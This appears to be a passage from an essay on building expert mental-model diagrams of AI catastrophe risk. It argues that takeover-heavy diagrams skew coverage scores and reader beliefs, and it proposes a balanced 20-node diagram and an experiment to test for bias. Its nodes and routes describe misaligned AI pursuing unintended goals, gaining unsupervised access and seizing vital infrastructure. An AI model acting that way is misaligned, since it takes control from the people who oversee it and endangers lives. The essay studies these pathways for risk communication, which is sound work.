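| | Takeover nodes | Misuse nodes | Gradual nodes | All nodes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, model A | 3 of 14 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
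| Ben, model A | 8 of 14 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Ana, model B | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 10 of 24 | 42% |
| Ben, model B | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 24 | 42% |

Under model A, Ben looks much better informed than Ana. The researchers would find that Ana had missed 11 takeover nodes, so they would write a leaflet about takeover. They would see little reason to explain gradual pathways to either respondent, because Ana matched both gradual nodes and Ben missed only two.

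Coverage contains hidden weights. It equals the fraction of each group of nodes that a respondent matches, multiplied by that group's share of the whole model. For Ana under model A, this gives

(0.7 × 3/14) + (0.2 × 1/4) + (0.1 × 2/2) = 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.30

Takeover therefore makes up 70% of the score, misuse 20% and gradual pathways 10%, though perhaps nobody intended the number of nodes to set these weights.

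The tie under model B doesn't prove that Ana and Ben know equally much, because giving each kind of risk a third of the score is also a choice. A team convinced that gradual pathways are the main danger might draw four takeover nodes, four misuse nodes and 16 gradual ones. Ben's eight takeover concepts would then have to share four nodes, so Ben could match at most six of 24 nodes (25%), while Ana would match at least eight (33%).

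The tie also doesn't require equal counts. If the researchers kept all of model A and added nodes for Ana's four leftover concepts, there would be 14 + 4 + 6 = 24 nodes. More than half would still be about takeover, but Ana and Ben would each match ten. The gap between them under model A comes entirely from the four concepts that had no node.

### Which experts draw the model

Experts who study the same problem often draw it differently. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2021) describes a workshop on Australian forest fires that divided people with varied backgrounds into groups. Each group listed the causes of fire and agreed on a diagram. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate. The organisers attributed such differences partly to personal experience and to the data that people in each line of work collect.

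The same paper describes a test in which 13 European research groups worked separately from the same data to estimate how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies after the Chernobyl accident. One group's estimates for 1987 were too high because it overestimated the caesium in people's diets. Its estimates for 1989 were mostly too low because it wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. Neither error involved bad faith or a lack of training, and a group of takeover specialists could produce something like model A just as innocently.

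*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) lists ways experts overlook routes to disaster, and two closely resemble gradual AI pathways. One is being slow to notice chronic, cumulative effects. People had long known that coal use led to mining accidents, but scientists were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems. The other is failing to anticipate that several systems can fail from a common cause. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. These are selected examples and don't show how often experts make such mistakes.

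A model can also omit a whole side of a controversy by design. *The Risks of Using Nuclear Energy Sources in Space* (Maharik and Fischhoff, 1992) compared the beliefs of 30 lay activists with an expert model, partly using statistical measures of their performance. A thesis on the same subject, *Public perceptions of the risks of an unfamiliar technology*, began with a model of the physical processes that could create the risk, and separately considered whether the public could take part in design decisions. Starting with a physical model is a sensible way to test whether people understand the physical danger, but an activist who cared mainly about who approves a launch could score badly on it without being wrong about anything. Bostrom warns that comparisons between experts and lay people can easily focus on knowledge and ignore differences in circumstances, motives and values.

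### What readers miss in a diagram

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice that a diagram is incomplete. They showed students a fault tree of reasons a car might fail to start. Some students saw the full tree, which had six main branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch on their tree.

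Students who saw a shorter tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". The experimenters calculated how large that category should have been by adding up estimates from people who saw the full tree. They later repeated the test with car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Participants | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree, if readers had allowed for the gap | "Other" on the short tree, as estimated |
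|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could still see. In the first group of students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, which is slightly too harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%. This difference is uncertain because the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, but even the mechanics moved less than half of the missing share to "other".

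The instructions had warned that the listed categories probably didn't cover every possibility. A caption under a takeover diagram saying that other pathways exist might therefore not help much. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail.

The same mistake could distort beliefs about AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that readers of a full diagram would attribute 40% of the danger to takeover, 30% to misuse, 25% to gradual pathways and 5% to anything else. If the diagram left out gradual pathways, "anything else" should rise to 30%. If readers moved only 16% of the missing share to "anything else", as the first group of students did, it would rise to only 9%. The rest would go to takeover and misuse. If it were split in proportion to their original shares, takeover would rise from 40% to 52%.

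People also attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when the tree showed them as two branches instead of one. The amount of detail inside a branch made little difference. If this holds for AI, a printed diagram could describe gradual pathways briefly without misleading readers, as long as those pathways had their own branch. But splitting takeover into "AI escapes" and "AI seizes control" would make it look like a bigger risk, even if the two branches together covered the same events as the original one.

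Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect missing branches: availability (they may not think of the missing causes), ambiguity (they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to) and credibility (they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important). If readers trust the source, a respected institute's name on an incomplete AI diagram would make the neglect worse, though the readers would be behaving reasonably. If the categories are ambiguous, someone who thinks of a slow loss of influence might count it under a branch labelled "humans lose control of AI". The estimate for that branch would then rise even though the reader hadn't overlooked anything.

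### Ease of imagining

People also judge an event to be likelier when they can easily imagine or remember an example of it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged frequency of lethal events*, asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how many Americans died each year from various causes. The participants usually knew which causes were very common and which were very rare, but they made large mistakes in between:

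| Cause of death | Estimated deaths per year | Actual deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 564 | 99 |
| Asthma | 506 | 1,886 |
| Homicide | 5,582 | 18,860 |
| Diabetes | 1,476 | 38,950 |

Participants thought that homicide killed nearly four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed about twice as many as homicide. They generally overestimated dramatic causes of death and underestimated undramatic ones that kill one person at a time and are common in a milder, nonfatal form. Newspapers had a similar bias. Two American newspapers printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The newspapers may have shaped readers' beliefs, or editors may have printed what already interested readers. Telling participants to avoid these biases did not help.

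Takeover is a dramatic risk, like a tornado, while gradual disempowerment is closer to diabetes. But the beginning of a gradual pathway is easy to imagine, since most people know someone who has lost a job. The end is harder to imagine. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what to worry about. Similarly, someone who has seen a factory close may expect AI to close more factories but never consider that a government might no longer need its citizens. The end of a takeover is easier to imagine because many films have shown it.

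Bostrom adds that a combination of circumstances can seem likelier than the general case if it makes a good story. A leaflet might describe an AI that copies itself, hides and then attacks a power grid. Readers could rate that sequence as more probable than "people lose control of AI", even though it cannot be, because it is only one of the ways people could lose control. The fault-tree results give some reason to doubt this effect, since extra detail about cars made little difference, but that detail was a list of faulty parts rather than a story, so the results may not apply here.

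The period a message covers can also make a slow risk look small. Slovic and colleagues discuss seat belts, which few Americans wore at the time. A fatal accident happened once in about 3.5 million trips, so leaving the belt off for one trip seemed harmless. Over a lifetime of 40,000 trips, however, the chance of dying was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about a third. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably. A leaflet that gave only this year's fall in human influence could likewise make a gradual pathway look harmless.

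Published AI diagrams describe takeover in more detail than gradual pathways, and surveys show that many people worry about jobs. If people talk in interviews as Ana does, a model built around takeover will necessarily lower their scores, though only real interviews could show by how much. The effect on readers is an inference from experiments about cars, diseases and accidents. It could be stronger for AI, because most people know less about AI than about why a car won't start, and so would depend more on the diagram. It could also be weaker if readers already hold firm views about AI and ignore the diagram.

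### Does takeover deserve more room?

Someone who thinks that takeover is by far the most likely catastrophe, or the one that could happen soonest, could reply that model A isn't biased. An expert model is supposed to focus on what matters for a decision, which is why radon researchers left out lead. If takeover could come within a few years and the slower pathways would take decades, people should learn about takeover first. Ana's remarks about strikes and taxes would then be true but peripheral, and Ben would deserve the higher score.

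Part of this is right. Suppose that experts agreed, after considering likelihood and urgency, that takeover should count for 70% of the score, misuse for 20% and gradual pathways for 10%. Applying those weights to the fractions that Ana and Ben matched in model B gives

Ana: (0.7 × 3/8) + (0.2 × 1/8) + (0.1 × 6/8) ≈ 36%

Ben: (0.7 × 8/8) + (0.2 × 2/8) + (0.1 × 0/8) = 75%

Ben is now even further ahead than under model A. This is fair if the experts have good reasons for the weights and state them openly.

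The number of nodes is a poor substitute for such weights, because it mostly reflects how finely someone has divided each pathway. Slovic and colleagues reproduce a fault tree for nuclear waste buried in a salt mine, with separate boxes for volcanic activity, accidental drilling and a badly sealed shaft, but a single box for a large meteorite or a nuclear weapon. Splitting that box in two would add a node without making either event more likely. In a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, an extra step can't raise the probability. Bostrom makes a related point, taken from the philosopher Paul Thompson, that a causal account can give reason to believe a risk is real but can't show which of two real risks is more serious.

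Takeover may have more nodes just because specialists have spent longer describing it. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation about as high as that from misalignment, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 14 nodes to two. However, such short-term estimates can't establish the right ratio either.

Urgency is a better reason for detail, because a fine-grained diagram helps a government choose between safeguards. Model A would also work fairly well in a study of what people know about takeover alone, but the score would measure only that. Calling the score a measure of knowledge of AI catastrophe would make Ana look ignorant of things the researchers never tried to measure.

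The argument about peripheral worries also holds for some respondents. A person who expects only a spell of unemployment has not described a catastrophe, and a coder should not record one. But Ana has given reasons why people might lose their influence and be unable to regain it. Model A has no arrow from unemployment to that outcome, and Ana and the people who built the model disagree about whether it should. Coding her remarks as peripheral would settle the disagreement in their favour before anyone had argued it.

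Bostrom notes that it isn't always easy to tell a misconception from a disagreement. Some people believe they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. This is probably a misconception, because although people can feel very strong fields, they are extremely unlikely to meet them in daily life. Specialists disagree about how governments would treat citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed, and nobody can measure that the way they can measure a field.

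There is also a risk of circularity, because experts' belief that takeover is the most likely catastrophe may depend partly on diagrams that leave out the alternatives. The mechanics knew that ignition faults stop cars from starting, but they still underestimated "all other problems" when the ignition branch was missing. An expert who estimates the chance of catastrophe while looking at model A could make the same mistake. Estimates made with model A are therefore weak evidence for drawing it that way, though this doesn't show that takeover is less likely than experts think.

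Adding four nodes to model A would do little harm, even for someone who remains convinced that takeover is the main danger. Takeover would keep all 14 of its nodes, and Ben's score would fall from 50% to 42%. Leaving out a node that turns out to matter can do far more harm. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* recounts that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists advising the British government modelled the protection of vulnerable people without allowing for agency staff who worked in several care homes. More than 20,000 people in care homes later died of the disease. Ian Hall, one of the modellers, admitted that they hadn't known how closely the homes were connected with the community, and thought that plenty of people could have told them if they had asked.

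## How could one diagram treat gradual risks, misalignment and misuse fairly?

Adding a few missing nodes to a takeover diagram is easy, but a diagram that covers every pathway soon becomes too big to use. In *Risk Communication*, the handbook that sets out the mental models approach, the method's founders, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, ask readers to use the book as "a field guide rather than a cookbook" and to innovate where the standard methods don't fit.

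### Four designs

The simplest design puts every node on one flat diagram. Coders work from a single list, and arrows can connect any two pathways. But if 20 causes each needed five nodes of detail, the diagram would hold 100 nodes, and the pathway that specialists had described at greatest length would fill most of it.

A layered diagram keeps the main diagram small and lets each broad node open into a more detailed one. Wu and Poh (2000), in *Decision-model construction with multilevel influence diagrams*, worked out how to do this without contradictions. They call the most abstract diagram the top-level diagram and the most detailed one the global diagram. Four pairs of operations convert between the two, and each operation in a pair reverses the other. In their stock market example, the user starts with one decision and one uncertain node, "investment", then adds market fluctuations and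 the investment environment as its causes. Later the user replaces "general economic indicators" with interest rates and a risk premium.

The levels have to agree. Suppose the top-level diagram gives a 10% chance of a major AI-assisted attack, and the detailed diagram adds a cause, which is how easily attackers can get dangerous AI. Access is easy with probability 20%. The chance of an attack is 30% if access is easy and 5% if it is hard. The total is then

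(0.2 × 0.30) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

and the levels match. If specialists later raise the chance of easy access to 60%, the total becomes 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, and someone has to correct the top level.

Wu and Poh's conditions also limit what a team can move to a lower level. A cause can move to a detailed diagram only if it affects the rest of the top-level diagram solely through the node it explains. Oversight affects both attacks and takeovers, so it has to stay on the top level. Merging several nodes into one is valid only if they all have the same effect on the nodes that follow. A sudden takeover might kill billions of people and a gradual loss of influence might kill nobody, so a single "loss of control" node would give the wrong number of deaths for at least one of them.

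Separate diagrams with a shared set of outcomes would be easier to read. Chin's six flowcharts come close to this design, although each has its own ending. Specialists could draw what they know best, and an editor could keep every chart to the same size. But real events may cross from one chart to another. In Chin's example, an AI race leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Separate charts also make responses awkward to code. A respondent's remark that companies are cutting corners to win the race belongs in the charts for misalignment, misuse and gradual pathways, and a coder who records it in all three counts one belief three times.

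The remaining design is an acyclic core with a causal loop diagram beside it. *Seven methods for mapping systems* (Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, 2023) reports that nodes in acyclic probability networks tend to have at most two incoming arrows, but that analysts can calculate with these networks. They seldom analyse causal loop diagrams formally. Using both would cover more of what experts know, though coders would have to learn two notations. If the gradual pathways appeared only in the loop diagram, readers might also see those pathways as secondary.

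| Design | Faithfulness to the mechanisms | Ease of coding | Legibility | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flat diagram | Good, but feedback needs unrolling | Good while the list is short | Poor | The most detailed pathway gets the most space |
| Layered diagram | Good, but feedback needs unrolling | Needs a rule about which level counts | Good on the top level | Easy to arrange on the top level |
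| Separate diagrams | Misses crossings | Shared causes appear several times | Good | Easy to arrange |
| Core with loop diagram | Best for feedback | Two charts to learn | Fair | Good if every pathway is in the core |

These ratings are judgements, because none of the research described so far compares the designs on interviews about AI. They favour combining a top-level acyclic core of about 20 nodes with more detail on lower levels and a small loop diagram alongside.

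### A worked example

The diagram below is an original illustration of that combination, not a published expert model, and no panel of experts has checked it. It has 20 nodes and 40 arrows and covers one five-year period. Every arrow runs from a lower-numbered node to a higher-numbered one, so there are no loops within the period.

| No. | Node | Role | What it measures | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
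| 1 | Competition | Shared cause | What a developer or state loses by delaying a model for six months | – |
| 2 | Citizens' pressure | Decision by citizens | How hard people push for limits on AI by voting, striking or protesting | – |
| 3 | Government rules | Decision by governments | How strict the enforced limits on building and using AI are | 1, 2 |
| 4 | Firms' safety effort | Decision by firms | Share of developers' spending that goes to safety | 1, 3 |
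| 5 | AI capability | Shared cause | The hardest tasks that AI can complete reliably | 1, 3 |
| 6 | Oversight quality | Shared cause | Share of serious faults and abuses that people catch before they do harm | 3, 4, 5 |
| 7 | Reliance on AI | Shared cause | Share of important work that would stop if AI were unavailable for a month | 1, 3, 5 |
| 8 | Unintended goals | Misalignment | Share of advanced AI systems pursuing goals their makers or users did not intend | 5, 6 |
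| 9 | Unsupervised access | Misalignment | Money, computers and machines that AI can use without human approval | 6, 7 |
| 10 | AI seizure of control | Misalignment | Share of vital infrastructure that AI runs against human orders | 5, 8, 9 |
| 11 | Harmful intent | Misuse | Number of groups trying to cause mass harm | – |
| 12 | Attackers' access | Misuse | How much useful help these groups can get from AI | 5, 6 |
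| 13 | AI-assisted attack | Misuse | Damage done directly by the worst attack | 8, 11, 12 |
| 14 | Bargaining power | Gradual | What firms and governments would lose if people withheld their work and taxes | 7 |
| 15 | Shared-model failure | Gradual | Largest number of vital services that one flaw disables together | 6, 7 |
| 16 | Resilience | Gradual | How quickly people can restore services and order without AI | 3, 7 |
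| 17 | Disrupted services | Outcome | Days without power, food or healthcare, and for how many people | 10, 13, 15, 16 |
| 18 | Deaths | Outcome | Number of people killed, from none to everyone | 10, 13, 17 |
| 19 | Public's influence | Outcome | How far major decisions depend on what most people want | 10, 14 |
| 20 | Leaders' influence | Outcome | How far the same decisions depend on what heads of government and companies want | 7, 10 |

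The misalignment, misuse and gradual pathways have three nodes each. Competitive erosion of oversight has no separate node because the nodes for competition, safety effort and oversight already cover it, and it makes every other pathway worse. The graded outcomes cover the end states in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment and notes that they may overlap. Only later periods show whether a loss is permanent. Critics who expect leaders to stay in control while everyone else loses influence could make the arrow from reliance to leaders' influence very weak or delete it.

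Some nodes need more careful definitions than they first appear to. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, defines competitive dynamics as a race that increases "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", which combines a cause with its effect. Two experts could agree that there is a race but disagree about whether it makes products less safe. They can express that disagreement only if the diagram has separate nodes for the race and for product safety, with an arrow between them.

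Reliance on AI needs similar care. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. It repeats a research priority from Kulveit and colleagues, which is to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. Node 7 counts a hospital that has to close when its AI fails, because the hospital depends on the AI, but not a doctor who only asks an AI for a second opinion.

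Each arrow also needs its own evidence, and several have little. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) doesn't directly support the arrow from competition to safety effort. Its three treatments varied only the maximum risk to the players themselves and kept the rivalry the same, so it can't show what more competition would do. The arrow from competition to government rules rests partly on one expert's comment, in the Delphi panel that Saeri and colleagues report, that race dynamics increase lobbying for deregulation.

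### Three routes and their crossings

A misalignment route through the diagram is:

competition → firms' safety effort → oversight quality → unintended goals → AI seizure of control → deaths

Developers under pressure spend less on safety, so checks catch fewer faults and more systems with unintended goals come into use. Some of these systems take over vital infrastructure, and people die. Most chances to prevent this come early, when firms can spend more on safety and governments can limit how capable AI becomes. Chin also places most safeguards against sudden loss of control at this stage, and suggests halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

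A misuse route is:

AI capability → attackers' access → AI-assisted attack → disrupted services → deaths

People can intervene both early and late in the misuse route. In Chin's example, a biological design tool helps someone make a weapon. Developers could limit what the tool can do, and governments could prepare for a pandemic so that it kills fewer people. In the diagram, government rules affect this route first through capability and oversight, and later through resilience.

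A gradual route is shorter:

competition → reliance on AI → bargaining power → public's influence

This is gradual disempowerment through the economy, and it can happen fully without any deaths. Citizens can push for rules that slow the handover or require ministries to keep staff who can work without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), another version of the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, adds that such a loss could plausibly lead to extinction, because people need a lot of resources to flourish. An expert who agrees could add arrows from nodes 19 and 20 to deaths in a later period.

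The routes to harm from gradual risks, misalignment and misuse meet at oversight. Suppose checks catch 90% of serious faults and abuses, and competition then lowers this to 80%. The share that gets through doubles, from 10% to 20%. If the chances of a takeover and a major attack rise in proportion, a 1% chance of a takeover becomes 2% and a 4% chance of a major attack becomes 8%. A seemingly modest fall in oversight would double both risks, and separate diagrams would show this only if someone compared them.

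Reliance on AI also links gradual risks to misalignment and misuse. A company that no longer has staff to approve each payment will let AI make payments unsupervised, which gives a misaligned system more ways to cause harm. A cyberattack does more damage in a country where people no longer know how to run hospitals without AI. If someone describes either sequence in an interview, their insight belongs to two families of risk.

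The arrow from unintended goals to attacks, which a diagram of misalignment alone would leave out, means that making unintended goals less likely can make attacks more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a terrorist. They think better techniques could in principle avoid this tradeoff, so the arrow's strength depends on how developers align their systems.

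*The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions that misuse can also enable misalignment. Someone might steal a model, remove its safeguards and release a system that nobody controls. The worked diagram omits this, but an expert could add an arrow from the node for attackers' access to the node for unintended goals without creating a loop.

### The loop diagram beside it

Five further arrows carry effects into the next period. Each of them completes one of the loops in the companion diagram:

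| Loop | What happens | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Weaker oversight at one firm → less safety effort by its rivals → weaker oversight | Reinforcing |
| Lost skills | More reliance on AI → less resilience → more reliance on AI | Reinforcing |
| Lost voice | More reliance on AI → less bargaining power → less public influence → weaker rules → more reliance on AI | Reinforcing |
| Accumulated damage | Disrupted services → less resilience → more disrupted services | Reinforcing |
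| Backlash | More reliance on AI → more pressure from citizens → stricter rules → less reliance on AI | Balancing |

The diagram includes a backlash loop because Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. This loop works against the loop for lost voice, and both run through government rules, so timing matters. Suppose strong pressure from citizens has a 60% chance of producing strict rules while the public still has a lot of influence, and a 10% chance once it has little. The same pressure would then be six times as likely to succeed if it came early. Paz similarly argues that the timing of regulation matters as much as its content, because some developments become very hard to reverse.

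### Rules for drafting

A team should begin with the decisions its audience faces. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin (2017), in *Informing public perceptions about climate change*, advise targeting a specific behaviour because this makes a message easier to write and understand. Kjærulff and Madsen, in *A Methodology for Acquiring Qualitative Knowledge for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, show that the decision also determines how much detail is needed. The owner of a car that won't start needs to know only that the ignition system is at fault to decide whether to call a mechanic, but the mechanic needs to know that the ignition cable is broken. Similarly, a voter choosing between AI policies needs less detail than an engineer designing a test for hidden goals.

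The experts should include people who disagree. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin consider this an ethical requirement when a subject is contested and involves values, and they recommend confidentiality so that experts can depart from the usual views in their field. For AI, the panel would need specialists in takeover, weapons and cybersecurity, along with economists, political scientists and some sceptics. They should describe the causes separately before they meet, because otherwise the first diagram they see may shape all the others. The experts don't need to learn the notation. Kjærulff and Madsen worked with robotics experts in four countries who rarely met in person. These experts broke a problem into a hierarchy of causes and listed the symptoms of each cause and the actions that could fix it. Modelling specialists then turned the lists into a diagram.

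The team should divide the pathways equally finely at the top level unless it states a reason not to. Equal division doesn't imply that the pathways are equally likely. Good reasons to depart from it include a decision that requires more detail about one pathway, or weak evidence for a pathway. For example, a panel convinced by Jedlička's argument that gradual disempowerment scenarios take uninterrupted AI progress for granted might give them fewer nodes. Knowing more about takeover is a reason to add detail at a lower level, where the fault-tree experiments suggest it would distort readers' estimates less.

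Coders should therefore calculate coverage from the top level only and report it separately for each family. Otherwise, detail on the lower levels would again act as a hidden weight. Ana's remarks about strikes and taxes would both match "bargaining power" and together count once, but the lower level would still record them as two different reasons.

Interviews should open with a broad question that doesn't mention takeover. The climate interviews began with "Tell me all about the issue of climate change", and a comparable opening for AI would be "Tell me all about how AI might affect people's lives over the coming decades." Even the word "catastrophe" could make people think of explosions, so the interviewer should save it for later. Whenever a respondent mentions a harm, the interviewer should ask what would happen next, whether the harm is unemployment or killer robots. Questions about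 specific pathways can come at the end, in a random order.

The coding scheme also needs a category for coherent pathways that the experts left out. A remark could qualify, whether or not the pathway is likely, if it includes a cause, a serious outcome and at least one step between them. For example, "People will let AI choose their friends, stop trusting anyone who disagrees with it, and end up unable to govern themselves" would qualify, but "AI is creepy" would not. If several respondents describe the same pathway, the team should take it back to the experts, who can add it or explain in writing why they reject it.

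### How to test for bias

To test for bias, a group of takeover specialists and a mixed panel could each draw a diagram of AI risk. Both diagrams would have 20 nodes, so that size can't explain any differences between them.

The first stage is coding the interview transcripts. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin say that new ideas usually run out after 10 to 15 interviews, but a comparison of scores needs more, perhaps 40. Two coders would apply the takeover specialists' diagram to all 40 transcripts, and two others would apply the mixed panel's. Three judges who had seen neither diagram would mark every passage that gives a coherent account of serious harm.

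Coverage will almost certainly differ between the diagrams, so a difference in scores proves little. The share of coherent accounts with no matching node is a better measure. If the takeover specialists' diagram fails to match 40% of the gradual accounts but only 5% of the takeover accounts, it is biased against gradual pathways. The reverse result for the mixed panel's diagram would show a bias against takeover. Each pair of coders would then list the gaps and mistakes that most need explaining. If the two lists are nearly the same, the bias has not affected the message.

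For the second stage, four writers would each write one short message from each list, so that one good writer could not decide the result. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin recommend language that an 11- or 12-year-old could read. They also suggest giving the control group material on an unrelated topic, because people who receive nothing tend to drop out. The researchers would randomly assign readers to one of four groups:

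- a message from the takeover specialists' diagram
- a message from the mixed panel's diagram
- a longer reference text, in which advocates of each view make their own case in equal space
- an unrelated text

The reference text is necessary because a message about takeover ought to make some readers think takeover is more likely, and that change could be learning rather than bias. Comparing each short message with the longer reference text shows how far the message moves readers from what they would think if they had heard every side.

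Readers would answer the same number of comprehension questions about each family, written by people who had not seen the messages. They would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and divide 100 points between takeover, misuse, gradual pathways and anything else, according to how likely each is to be the cause. Finally, they would divide an imaginary budget between policies, such as testing models for hidden goals, keeping dangerous tools from attackers, and training staff to work without AI. If the points for a pathway typically vary by 20 from person to person (the standard deviation), the number of readers needed in each group to detect an average shift of five points is about

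2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 250

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual values for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Four groups would need about 1,000 readers, and more if the four writers' messages turned out to differ a lot.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Readers of the takeover specialists' message give gradual pathways far fewer points than readers of the reference text, and takeover far more | The message tilts beliefs toward takeover |
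| Readers of the mixed panel's message give takeover far fewer points than readers of the reference text | The mixed panel's diagram tilts beliefs the other way |
| Estimates match the reference group's, but budgets differ | The messages affect priorities by some other route, such as fear or the policies they mention |
| Neither message differs much from the reference text | The choice of diagram matters little to readers, and the simpler one will do |

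The researchers should publish these interpretations, and how large a shift would count, before collecting data. They should also repeat the questions a month later, since a difference that fades within days would matter much less for how people vote.

### Would a story or a simulation do better?

Someone could object that gradual risks don't belong in a diagram. Kasirzadeh's story of 2040 shows how small harms combine more clearly than a diagram can, and a simulation can show a slow decline more fully than arrows can. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn describe alternatives of both kinds. Participants can draw a picture of a situation with hardly any rules, or analysts can build a numerical model to work out the consequences of their assumptions.

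The objection may well be right for readers. Adding a group that reads a story with the same content to the test above could settle part of it. But researchers still need something to code interviews against, and a story is a poor standard because it follows only one path. A respondent who understood the mechanism perfectly but expected a pandemic instead of a power cut would fail to match it. A simulation is also a poor standard because it needs exact numbers for things nobody has measured, and most respondents will not supply any.

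Stories also help find faults in a diagram, because someone can try to trace each one from node to node. Most of Kasirzadeh's story fits the worked diagram. An AI-assisted attack hits a society with little resilience, services fail, and resilience falls further in the next period. The years of manipulation that leave people unable to trust one another fit badly, because the diagram has no node for culture. "Public's influence" would stay high even if AI had changed what people want and governments then gave it to them. An expert who considers culture the main route to disempowerment could fairly call the diagram biased, and a revision would need at least one more node.
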